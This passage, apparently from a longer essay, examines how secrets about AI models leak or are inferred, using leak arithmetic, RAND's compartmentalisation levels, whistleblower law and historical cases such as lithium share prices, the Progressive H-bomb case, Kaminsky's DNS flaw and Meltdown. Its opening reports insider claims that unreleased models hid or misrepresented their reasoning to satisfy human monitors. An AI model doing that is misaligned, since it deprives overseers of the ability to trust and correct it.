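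The Axios article of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on many more people, citing over two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers had found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

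The article disclosed the models' existence and gave a rough idea of how capable they were. It gave no test scores, and the training technique it described was already public. Neither company's published reply denied that such models existed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of one recent model's training to improve security.

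Some of this was already public. In August Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company reported a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. That fits poorly with "far more powerful", unless Mills's sources meant later models. The same month, Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably do what their developers intended (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

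Outsiders cannot check how widespread the alarm is. Two dozen people are a small part of the two companies' staff, some of the sources worked elsewhere, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. Business Today's *Stop training new models* and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relayed the story without adding sources inside the companies. The IBTimes UK article did include some second-hand support from Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI laboratories had begun to shift in June.

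### What people say in conversation

Casual talk is harder to document because it usually leaves no record, but some talk about GPT-4's design became public. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it withheld the size and architecture, citing competition and safety. In June, George Hotz, a programmer who had never worked at OpenAI, said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight networks of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta, replied publicly that he might have heard the same, and that people passed such information around but did not want to say it out loud.

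A newsletter, SemiAnalysis, soon published a longer account that gave a similar total of about 1.8 trillion parameters but divided the model into 16 networks. In 2024 Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI uses, showed a slide that referred to a 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT model with this kind of design. OpenAI did not confirm either version. If they were broadly right, part of a method had leaked within a few months, and engineers at competing companies had apparently heard about it before the public did.

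Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in a June 2024 essay that people in the industry chattered about their work at San Francisco parties and that thousands had access to the most important secrets. He was arguing for much tighter security, so he had a reason to describe existing arrangements harshly. Security specialists later gave a similar account to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

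### What companies expose by mistake

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos by accident twelve days before it announced the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that drafts for the company's blog were in a publicly searchable file store. The blog's software made each uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had separately found the material, and Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were old logos and banners, but one described a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic closed public access after Fortune alerted it, and blamed "human error".

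One draft announced the model and called it both Mythos and Capybara. It described a tier above Opus, until then Anthropic's largest, with "dramatically higher scores" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also claimed that the model was far better than any other at attacking computer systems, and set out a plan to give defenders access first. According to The Decoder, the drafts added that the model was very expensive to run and that Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient before any general release.

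This leak is unusually easy to check because Anthropic confirmed the main point the same day and published a great deal in April. The draft was right about the name Mythos, the cybersecurity risk and the early access for defenders, but less reliable about what would happen afterwards. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in April that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). He said feedback from early testers had persuaded the company to launch the way it did. In June the public got Fable 5 instead, which Fortune (2026) described as the first widespread release from that class of model.

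The files thus revealed that the model existed and how capable Anthropic thought it was, but they did not reveal any method. They were also drafts of the company's advertising. A leaked claim that a model is far ahead of its rivals deserves no more trust than the same claim in a press release, although readers may trust it more because they were not supposed to see it.

The exposure may also have made insiders more willing to talk, since discussing a secret gives away less, and is probably less risky, once the public knows it exists. Soon afterwards, according to NDTV, senior AI developers and government officials told Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, that coming models were "scary good" at breaking into complex networks, and VandeHei named Mythos as a particular concern.

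Models themselves have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. People can also use a model without permission even when nobody copies its weights. Kutuzov's *Particularly dangerous* relayed a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Those users could have learned how capable it was by trying it, whatever Anthropic chose to publish.

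### Why some methods are hard to keep secret

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company would need to do to protect an algorithmic insight. The team asked 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, which ways of obtaining one were feasible for which kinds of adversary, and which precautions would help. They also searched published research and interviewed eight experts at greater length.

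Methods are valuable enough to attract spies. The report cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas a stolen set of weights provides only one model. But the thief also needs compute, data and skilled engineers to apply the method. A small group might get more out of techniques that improve a finished model, since these often take few resources to use.

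Four properties affect how hard an insight is to keep secret. One is size, because a person can remember a trick that fits in a few sentences but not tens of thousands of lines of code. Another is how many employees need the insight to do their jobs. A third is where it is kept, since the same training recipe may exist in code, in a slide presentation and in several people's heads, each of which needs different protection. The last is whether outsiders can detect the insight by observing the finished product. They can easily notice that a model reasons in steps before answering, but a subtle improvement in training may leave no visible trace.

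Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider how easily an insight transfers to other models and how long it stays valuable, which together determine how much an adversary would want it. They found no strong link between how important an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the transformer changed the whole field, yet it is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or, according to workshop participants, a conversation at a party.

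The report lists 44 ways for an adversary to obtain an insight, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six additions include questioning people who know the insight, watching or listening to them at work, and exploiting former employees. The experts consistently treated leaks through people as the most serious threat, including employees who accidentally reveal something in a conference talk or a social conversation. Even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as careless former employees and badly configured systems. A configuration mistake exposed Anthropic's blog drafts.

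This ranking reflects the experts' judgement, not measured rates of leakage. Most of the 20 experts came from security, and only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety. People who have spent their careers on human intelligence or network security may overrate the threats they know best. But the ranking agrees with the public record, in which nearly every important AI leak began with something a person said or a setting they got wrong.

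### Compartmentalisation and its cost

The experts strongly agreed that a company protecting its methods needs compartmentalisation, dividing information among groups so that each person learns only what their work requires. A spy or a careless employee can then give away only their group's part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels, each intended to stop a stronger class of adversary than the last, from a hobbyist with up to $1,000 to a state that devotes about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to one operation.

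| Level | Intended to stop | How the company divides its information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No division beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Named compartments, with access lists, separate non-disclosure agreements and monitoring of transfers |
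| 4 | Most state-backed operations | Separate encryption for each compartment, and two-person approval for the most sensitive material |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Separate buildings and suppliers, and no staff shared between the most sensitive compartments |

In one of the report's examples, a scientist who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader judges what she needs and gives her a summary. At level 3, a researcher with access to the recipe writes a version that leaves out its techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe, and her question goes through administrative staff who are not cleared to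 see the technical content.

When research is divided into compartments, a researcher gets less information at each step and waits longer for it. She may also fail to ask a useful question because she doesn't know what another group has discovered. Turner predicted plutonium and experiments at Berkeley supported his prediction, but he and the Berkeley researchers had not connected the same facts. Compartments would make such connections rarer. They also hinder AI research, because improvements in data, architecture and training often depend on each other.

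At the strictest level, a company might also ban remote work on its most valuable methods, restrict travel and house staff on site. The experts disagreed sharply about whether such measures were worth the loss of productivity, though neither side denied that loss or the threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers may already have the first two levels in place, that the third is within reach of an ordinary company, and that the fourth and fifth might require government help.

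### A simple model of leaks

Suppose N people know a secret for t years, and each leaks it independently at a constant rate of h per year. The expected number of leaks is hNt, and the chance of no leaks is exp(−hNt), which falls exponentially as N grows.

The table uses an illustrative leak rate of 0.005, or one leak a year for every 200 people. Nobody has measured the true rate for AI companies.

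| People who know | Chance of no leak in 3 months | In 1 year | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 100 | 88% | 61% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.7% | Practically zero |

A company that compartmentalises its secrets should expect about as many leaks as before, but each would reveal far less. With the same numbers, if the company divides 1,000 people into 50 groups of 20 and gives each group its own secret, any one secret has a 90% chance of lasting the year. The chance that all 50 last is still 0.7%.

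Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to estimate how long popular conspiracy theories could have stayed secret if they were true. He based the leak rate on three real scandals: the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee study (in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated), and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about four leaks per year per million people who know the secret to some 60 times that. A secret shared by 1,000 people would have a 99.6% chance of lasting a year at the lowest rate and a 78% chance at the highest.

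Both figures are far more optimistic than the 0.7% in the table, and Grimes's choice of cases should have made them too pessimistic, because he could study only secrets that had come out. His count of people in the Snowden case had the opposite effect. He included about 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole workforce, although many of them probably knew nothing about the programme. Including people who had no secret to tell makes those who did seem more discreet than they were.

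Grimes soon had to correct his equations, which worked only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. If conspirators died off, the equations could show the chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In the *Correction*, he replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as the number changes. He said his conclusions still held because they had assumed a constant number.

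Grimes's formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* still treats the probability that at least one person leaks in a year as though it were a rate. A probability cannot exceed one, so the expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year, however many people know. This hardly matters for 1,000 people at his low rates. At the illustrative rate of 0.005, however, his formula gives them a 37% chance of keeping the secret for a year. If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking, the correct figure would be 0.995^1,000, or 0.7%.

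Grimes's low rate looks much too low for AI companies. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people knew about the unreleased models in Mills's article and that 24 of them spoke to her over a year. That would be a rate of 0.0024, about half the rate in the table and nearly 600 times Grimes's lowest estimate. This rate leaves out everyone who spoke to a different reporter.

The rate probably varies with the kind of secret. Mills's sources thought the public was in danger and wanted people to know. That motive gives people a reason to reveal a model's existence and level, but seldom its training recipe. Few readers would understand a recipe, and editors would rarely print it. Its most likely audience is an engineer at another company, who may hear it at a party or from a new colleague who learned it at a previous job.

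Leaks are not independent either. VandeHei's sources spoke after the blog drafts had leaked, and employees who share a worry may decide together to go to the press. This correlation makes a leak less likely in a quiet year than the formula implies, and several leaks at once more likely in a bad year.

### Non-disclosure agreements and dismissals

Companies try to reduce leaks by penalising disclosure. Most AI employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but in May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI also required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and even mentioning the agreement could break it. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released former employees from the promise.

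Such a contract probably deters many people, since the shares can be worth more than years of salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. But the contract itself became a damaging story and gave former employees a grievance. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked AI companies not to punish staff for raising concerns about risk, including in public if internal channels failed.

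A company that dismisses an employee for leaking also warns the remaining staff not to leak. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he was dismissed for sending three outside researchers a document about safety and security for comment, after removing anything sensitive. If so, the dismissal may have discouraged ordinary scientific discussion as well as leaks. Dismissed employees also still know the secret, so the model includes them in N, the number of people who know it, even though they no longer have a job to lose.

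Deterrence would have to be very strong to protect a widely shared secret. Halving the illustrative leak rate would raise the chance that 1,000 people all stay silent for a year from 0.7% to only 8%. To reach 90%, the company would have to cut the rate by a factor of nearly 50, or tell about 20 people rather than 1,000.

### Whistleblower laws

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bar frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious problems. They cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that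 could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company must pay their legal fees if they win.

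SB 53 does not protect people who talk to reporters. An engineer who tells Axios that a model has an alarming new ability can still be fired or sued, and so can one who reports a surprising result to officials without good reason to think it dangerous. Similarly, a 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret only if they do so in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of the law.

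These laws should therefore make employees more willing to inform officials, and may make some less likely to call a newspaper, because a worried person who gets an answer has less reason to seek publicity. RAND's security levels reflect the same reasoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, among the basic measures for keeping methods secret, and add separate non-disclosure agreements for each compartment at level 3.

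An official channel may not satisfy people who think the public should know. After the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", IBTimes UK reported. A confidential report to the attorney general would not achieve that, and letting employees safely make one does not settle whether the public has a right to the information. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports, which may first indicate how often AI employees use this protected channel.

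## How can outsiders work out a secret without a leak?

A company could lose a secret even if its staff never spoke to anyone, because secret work has effects that outsiders can see. Suppliers get bigger orders, or programmers rush out a fix that nobody seems to need. Outside inference means working out a withheld fact from such signs, as Flerov did when he noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from American journals.

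### How much a clue is worth

An observer starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely the secret is before any new evidence. Suppose one firm in ten has a secret project, and the observer sees one firm rent an unusually large building. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that observation is if the firm has the project than if it doesn't. If 80% of firms with the project would rent such a building, and 20% of the others would do so for ordinary reasons, the ratio is 4.

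The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. A second observation with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 12 to 9, or 57%.

The second step is valid only if seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely, both among firms with the project and among firms without it. If the second sign is a newspaper report of the same rental, the observer has learned nothing new, and the probability stays at 31%. The table shows the same reasoning with 1,000 imaginary firms, assuming that 60% of firms with the project and 20% of the others show the second sign.

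| | Firms with the project | Firms without it | Share with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Firms that show the first sign | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Firms that show both signs, if independent | 48 | 36 | 57% |
| Firms that show both signs, if the second only repeats the first | 80 | 180 | 31% |

Most firms that show the first sign don't have the project, even though the sign is four times as common among firms that do. This is because the base rate, the share of all firms that have the project, is low. If it were only 1%, the same two independent signs would raise the probability that a firm has the project to just 11%.

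Looking for many signs also produces false alarms. If each of 20 unrelated signs appears by chance at 5% of ordinary firms, an observer who checks all 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one at a firm that has no secret. If the observer then reports only the signs that turned up, the evidence will look much stronger than it is.

A decoy weakens a clue by making it more common where there is no secret. If some firms without a project rented large buildings to worry their rivals, raising the share of such firms that rent them from 20% to 40%, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2 and the probability after the first sign from 31% to 18%. Decoys work best when they are cheap. The American censors who asked editors in 1943 not to mention uranium could add hafnium to the list at no cost, but few firms would rent a building just to mislead people.

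Silence can also be evidence of secret work if observers expected the group to publish. Suppose a research group has a 90% chance of publishing in a given year if its work is ordinary, and a 30% chance if its work is secret. A year without papers is then seven times as likely if the work is secret (70% against 10%), so an observer who had put the chance of secret work at 10% would raise it to 44%. If the group seldom published anyway, its silence would be almost no evidence of secrecy.

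By the same arithmetic, a paper from that group should lower the observer's suspicion, so a group with a secret could hide it by continuing to publish harmless work. It could also stay silent all the time, so that observers learn nothing from its silence. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it held records on the *Glomar Explorer*, an answer that protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when it has no records.

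### Armen Alchian and the bomb's fuel

Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, used share prices to identify the fuel of a new kind of hydrogen bomb. The first US hydrogen bomb, tested in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen that had to be kept extremely cold. A bomb that an aircraft could carry needed a more practical fuel. RAND's economists wondered which metal this fuel contained, but their colleagues in physics and engineering refused to tell them.

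Alchian's short list of candidates included beryllium, thorium, thallium and lithium. In the RAND library, he used a government yearbook to find out which companies produced each metal. He then telephoned a stockbroker for their share prices. Most had barely moved, but the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen steeply. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND's head told him to withdraw it.

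The memorandum is lost. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from share prices printed in newspapers. He concentrated on four companies and left out producers such as DuPont and Westinghouse, which were so large and diversified that a government order for one metal would hardly have affected their shares.

| Company and metal | 31 December 1953 | 26 February 1954 | 30 December 1954 | Rise from first date to last |
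|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America (lithium) | $5.125 | $8.875 | $28.75 | 461% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | $24.75 | $27.25 | $40.50 | 64% |
| American Smelting and Refining (thallium) | $28.00 | $28.625 | $45.00 | 61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | $14.50 | $12.75 | $23.50 | 62% |

The middle date was the last trading day before Castle Bravo, the first American test of a bomb fuelled by solid lithium deuteride. The bomb exploded in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers expected. By 23 March, Lithium Corporation's shares had reached $13.125, 48% above their price before the test.

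Alchian was right about lithium, but his account of how he worked it out does not match the share prices. He recalled that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote the memorandum in January, before the Castle Bravo test. The shares actually fell to $3.50 in September 1953 and ended the year at $5.125, slightly below where they started. They did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Either he misremembered the prices or he did the study later than he thought.

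The date matters because the secret was already getting out. In 1952 *Popular Science* speculated that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954 *The Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new, top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones, and named the Lithium Corporation as a lithium producer. If Alchian used prices from March, he confirmed what the newspaper had already printed, but if he wrote in early January, he was ahead of that report with weaker evidence.

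Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the earlier period by using the first seven months of 1953 as a comparison period to estimate how the shares normally behaved, then looking for unusual gains in the rest of the year. In his simplest model, the Lithium Corporation's gains were statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December. This result was less convincing when he ended the comparison period a month earlier. When he included later data in his estimate of normal behaviour, the significance mostly disappeared until late March 1954. Struby points out that a non-significant result does not prove that nothing unusual happened.

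The share price could also have risen because the company's ordinary business was improving. On 30 November it reported a profit of $113,071 for the first nine months of 1953, compared with $16,446 a year earlier. Manufacturers were buying more lithium for greases and ceramics, which together took about two-thirds of the supply in 1954. The unusual gains began before the report, but some traders may have known about the profit in advance. A rise in the share price was therefore fairly likely even if the bomb used another metal.

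Some of the people buying the shares may have known about the bomb. The courts did little to stop insider trading in the 1950s, and Newhard thinks the rise before the test suggests inside information. If so, Alchian detected many small leaks at once without needing to know who was responsible for any of them.

Alchian identified only the fuel. The existence of hydrogen bombs was already public, and he could not have learned from share prices how to ignite the fuel or build the rest of the weapon. His inference depended largely on having a short list of candidates. If four metals had seemed equally likely, a price rise with a likelihood ratio of 6 would have raised lithium's probability from 25% to 67%. With 40 equally likely materials, the same rise would have raised it to only 13%. He also needed at least one candidate metal whose producer was small enough for a secret order to affect its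 share price.

### Howard Morland and the *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons, tried to work out the rest of the design. In early 1979 he drafted an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. A Kirkus review of his later book lists his sources as encyclopedia articles, college physics textbooks, technical papers, interviews with scientists, and government-approved visits to weapons factories.

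He worked out the design by combining facts that were each harmless alone. He could learn from a textbook what physics allowed, and from a factory visit what kinds of parts the government made. Any design he proposed had to fit both. The interviews make his method harder to classify, because a scientist who corrects a wrong guess, or pointedly doesn't, may unintentionally reveal something secret, which would count as a small leak.

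On 9 March 1979, at the government's request, a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the article's contents secret by default. As the press-freedom lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979), this theory did not require the government to show that Morland had obtained a classified document or that anyone had leaked to him. Under this theory, an outsider who reasoned correctly from public sources could break the law.

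Experts disagreed about the danger. Judge Warren cited a statement in favour of censorship by Hans Bethe, one of the best-known physicists of the century. Morland writes in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that the defence's star witness was Ray Kidder, a nuclear weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California who supported publication. Most readers could not have judged who was right, because properly checking Morland's account required knowing the real design.

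However, the government's lawsuit gave everyone a reason to think that Morland was at least partly right, because officials would have been much less likely to sue over an amateur's mistaken sketch. Anyone who guards a secret against inference faces this dilemma, since objecting to a correct guess helps to confirm it.

In September, six months into the case, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had also studied the bomb's design, and the government gave up its attempt to stop the magazine. EBSCO says the government gave up because the information had appeared elsewhere. *At Last*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from that month, noted that the government had admitted the supposed secrets were available in public libraries and scientific journals.

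*The Progressive* published the article unchanged in November 1979, although Morland had by then found technical errors in it. The magazine's editors wrote that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but when physicists argue in a lawsuit over what is secret, they are bound to draw attention to the important points.

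Officials were more cautious in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford submitted his history of the hydrogen bomb for review. The Department of Energy asked for extensive changes but did not try to force him to make them, according to FAS's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). The request alone attracted attention, with *The New York Times* reporting the dispute and the book rising to first place in Amazon's nuclear physics category.

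Morland worked out the method in outline, with mistakes. Building a working hydrogen bomb would also have required detailed engineering, rare materials and a fission bomb to set it off. He had to know enough physics to tell a plausible design from an impossible one. He also knew from the start that a solution existed, because the United States had been testing hydrogen bombs since 1952, so he didn't face the doubt that had slowed the original designers.

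### How a software fix can reveal the flaw

Alchian and Morland studied a secret that its owners meant to keep indefinitely. In coordinated disclosure, a software flaw only has to stay secret until users have installed a fix. But the fix is a clue to the flaw, because anyone can compare the program before and after the update and ask what the change was meant to prevent. The problem is worse for open-source software such as Linux, because its developers work in public and outsiders can read a fix before it is finished.

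Two large embargoes ended early after outsiders started asking that question.

| | DNS flaw | Meltdown and Spectre |
|---|---|---|
| Companies began preparing | By March 2008 | June 2017 |
| Fix became visible | 8 July 2008 | From October 2017, in Linux |
| Planned date for details | 6 August 2008 | 9 January 2018 |
| Details became public | 21 July 2008 | 3 January 2018 |
| Days early | 16 | 6 |

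### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fundamental flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Software makers prepared fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that he had found a serious flaw, but asked other researchers not to speculate about it until he explained it at the Black Hat conference on 6 August, so that organisations had time to install the fixes.

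The flaw let an attacker send people to the wrong address. When a DNS server looks up a name, it attaches a random number to its query and accepts the first reply with the same number. There are 65,536 possible numbers, so a forger will usually guess wrong. The server then stores the true answer for a while and does not send another query for that name. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could get around this by requesting a series of made-up names within the same domain, since each new name triggered a new query and allowed another guess. One correct guess was enough to redirect the whole domain. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) reports that Kaminsky could do this in less than ten seconds.

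The fix made servers also vary the port, a second number that the reply had to match, which raised the number of combinations to as many as 4 billion. This helped only against someone guessing at replies, so it was a strong hint about the kind of attack Kaminsky had found. How the attacker got so many guesses remained secret.

On 21 July, 13 days after the announcement, the German security researcher Halvar Flake published an answer in *DNS Speculation* (2008). He said he had done almost no work on internet protocols and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS. He correctly proposed that the attacker would ask for many invented names and put a false address for the domain's server in the forged replies. He thought his solution was "almost certainly wrong" and asked for corrections.

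Flake's one important mistake was to invent a new domain for each query instead of new names within the target's domain. Sotirov (2008), in *DNS "leak"*, judged that Flake had 95% of the attack right and that anyone who knew DNS well would soon have found the rest.

An insider's blog supplied the missing part the same day, so nobody had to work it out. Kaminsky had told Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano about the flaw in confidence, and the company had an explanation ready for August. *DNS issue accidentally leaked?* (Dagon, 2008) reports that this explanation went online shortly after Flake's post, apparently by mistake. Matasano soon removed it and Ptacek apologised, but others had already copied it. The secret therefore escaped through both inference and a leak. Flake's guess gave outsiders most of the method, and Matasano's post confirmed that he was on the right track and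 added what he had missed.

Flake had argued that the request for silence gained no time. If an ordinary security expert needed N days to work out the flaw, he reasoned, a talented criminal with money at stake might need only a quarter as long. If nobody speculates in public, defenders never find out what N is, and may believe they have a month when they have a day. By that ratio, his own 13 days would suggest that a criminal needed about three, though he had made up the ratio to illustrate the point.

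The record of the following week supports Kaminsky better. Somebody published working attack code on 23 July, two days after the details came out, and the first possible attacks were reported on 28 July, according to CircleID's *Day 30*. Skilled criminals might have used the flaw earlier without anyone noticing. But less skilled criminals, who are far more numerous, didn't need to work out the flaw themselves once someone had published it. By 6 August the fix protected only about 42% of broadband users.

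Silence also made decisions harder for the people expected to act. Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist who advised managers, complained in *Speculation* (2008) that he couldn't just tell executives to "trust Dan" when they had to weigh the costs and benefits of urgent work. He also thought that asking people not to speculate drew the attention it was meant to avoid.

Kaminsky had disclosed the flaw's existence and level himself, so outsiders only had to work out the method. They needed to know how DNS worked, which any textbook could teach them, and that it contained a flaw worth finding. Edge remarks that the flaw had gone unnoticed for around 25 years. Once Flake knew it was there, he worked out most of it in under two weeks.

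### Meltdown and Spectre

The companies preparing fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that became public in January 2018, tried to hide even the existence of a problem. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had already written a change to Linux, called KAISER, to defend against a lesser weakness. According to the Taipei Times (2018), they did not know at first that it would also help to prevent Meltdown. Linux developers could therefore work on KAISER in public and explain it by its original purpose, without mentioning the more serious flaw.

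The cover story did not explain why developers were adding KAISER so quickly. KAISER separated the memory of the operating system's core from that of ordinary programs, a fundamental change that would slow computers by an estimated 5%. In *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (20 December 2017), Corbet wrote that developers would normally debate such a change for years, but had accepted parts of this one at a stage when they usually allowed only important fixes. He concluded that it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline."

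Soon after Christmas, a developer at the chip maker AMD submitted another change to Linux and nearly revealed the flaw, according to an Ars Technica article quoted on TechPowerUp. On 1 January, a programmer who did not usually follow security pieced the clues together in a blog post, python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018). The programmer wrote in the first sentence that apparently all modern processors of a common type had an embargoed flaw, and that a complete fix would require new hardware.

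The post relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Developers had adopted the change in less than three months, although it could make some tasks much slower.
- Somebody had removed comments from the code, and the main file of documentation was missing.
- The code checked for an affected processor at startup, just as Linux did for a famous older hardware fault.
- Microsoft had begun making a similar change to Windows in November.
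- Staff of Intel, Amazon and Google were taking part in the discussion.
- Experts who would normally have written about such a change were saying nothing.

The hurry and the missing documentation were not independent clues, because both came from the same small group of Linux developers, and people working fast may neglect documentation for innocent reasons. Microsoft's change was better evidence because it came from a separate company, though Microsoft could have copied a good idea from the published Austrian research. The experts' silence was informative because this was a controversial change, with significant drawbacks, to a system they usually discussed at length.

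The blogger correctly inferred that the flaw existed, was serious, and threatened cloud computing companies. But he wrongly suspected that the method was Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory chips, because the Graz researchers had recently published a paper on it. He described his post as mostly guesswork.

Others soon worked out how to exploit the flaw. *The Register* published *Kernel-memory-leaking Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) on 2 January, and an updated copy describes a doctoral student in Amsterdam who had written a program that used the flaw to read protected memory. Google published six days early, on 3 January, and *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) gave existing reports and growing speculation as the reason. The change to Linux dealt only with Meltdown, but the companies had planned to announce Meltdown and Spectre together,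 so they disclosed both early.

Some engineers had been counting on those six days, and All About Circuits quotes one who said many people were still testing their fixes when the news came out. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argued in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that such flaws are especially hard to keep secret because many companies have to prepare and distribute the fix. Even so, the embargo had lasted about seven months, and Willison (2018), in *14th January 2018*, found it "pretty amazing" that so many people had kept the secret until a week before the planned date.

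The observers who realised the Linux change had a hidden purpose needed much more background than Flake did. Anyone could read the code, but only someone who knew how slowly Linux developers normally accept such changes could tell that they were rushing this one. Corbet recognised that they were working to a security deadline about three weeks before the planned announcement, without knowing what the flaw was.

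## What do hiring and staff movements reveal?

A secret project needs staff, and hiring or moving them leaves records that outsiders can sometimes read. There is almost no evidence for the famous Second World War story that a magazine editor noticed his subscribers' changes of address and detected the atomic bomb laboratory from them. There is good evidence that the government investigated him.

### *Astounding Science Fiction* and Los Alamos

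"Deadline", Cleve Cartmill's science-fiction story about a uranium bomb, got past the wartime censors and appeared in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Cartmill had proposed a story about a "super-bomb", and the editor, John W. Campbell, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and read widely about atomic energy, supplied the science by letter. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) quotes Campbell's assurance, in August 1943, that researchers had already separated pounds of uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. Campbell was passing off a guess as fact, and it was wrong, since the Manhattan Project's separation plants were not yet running.

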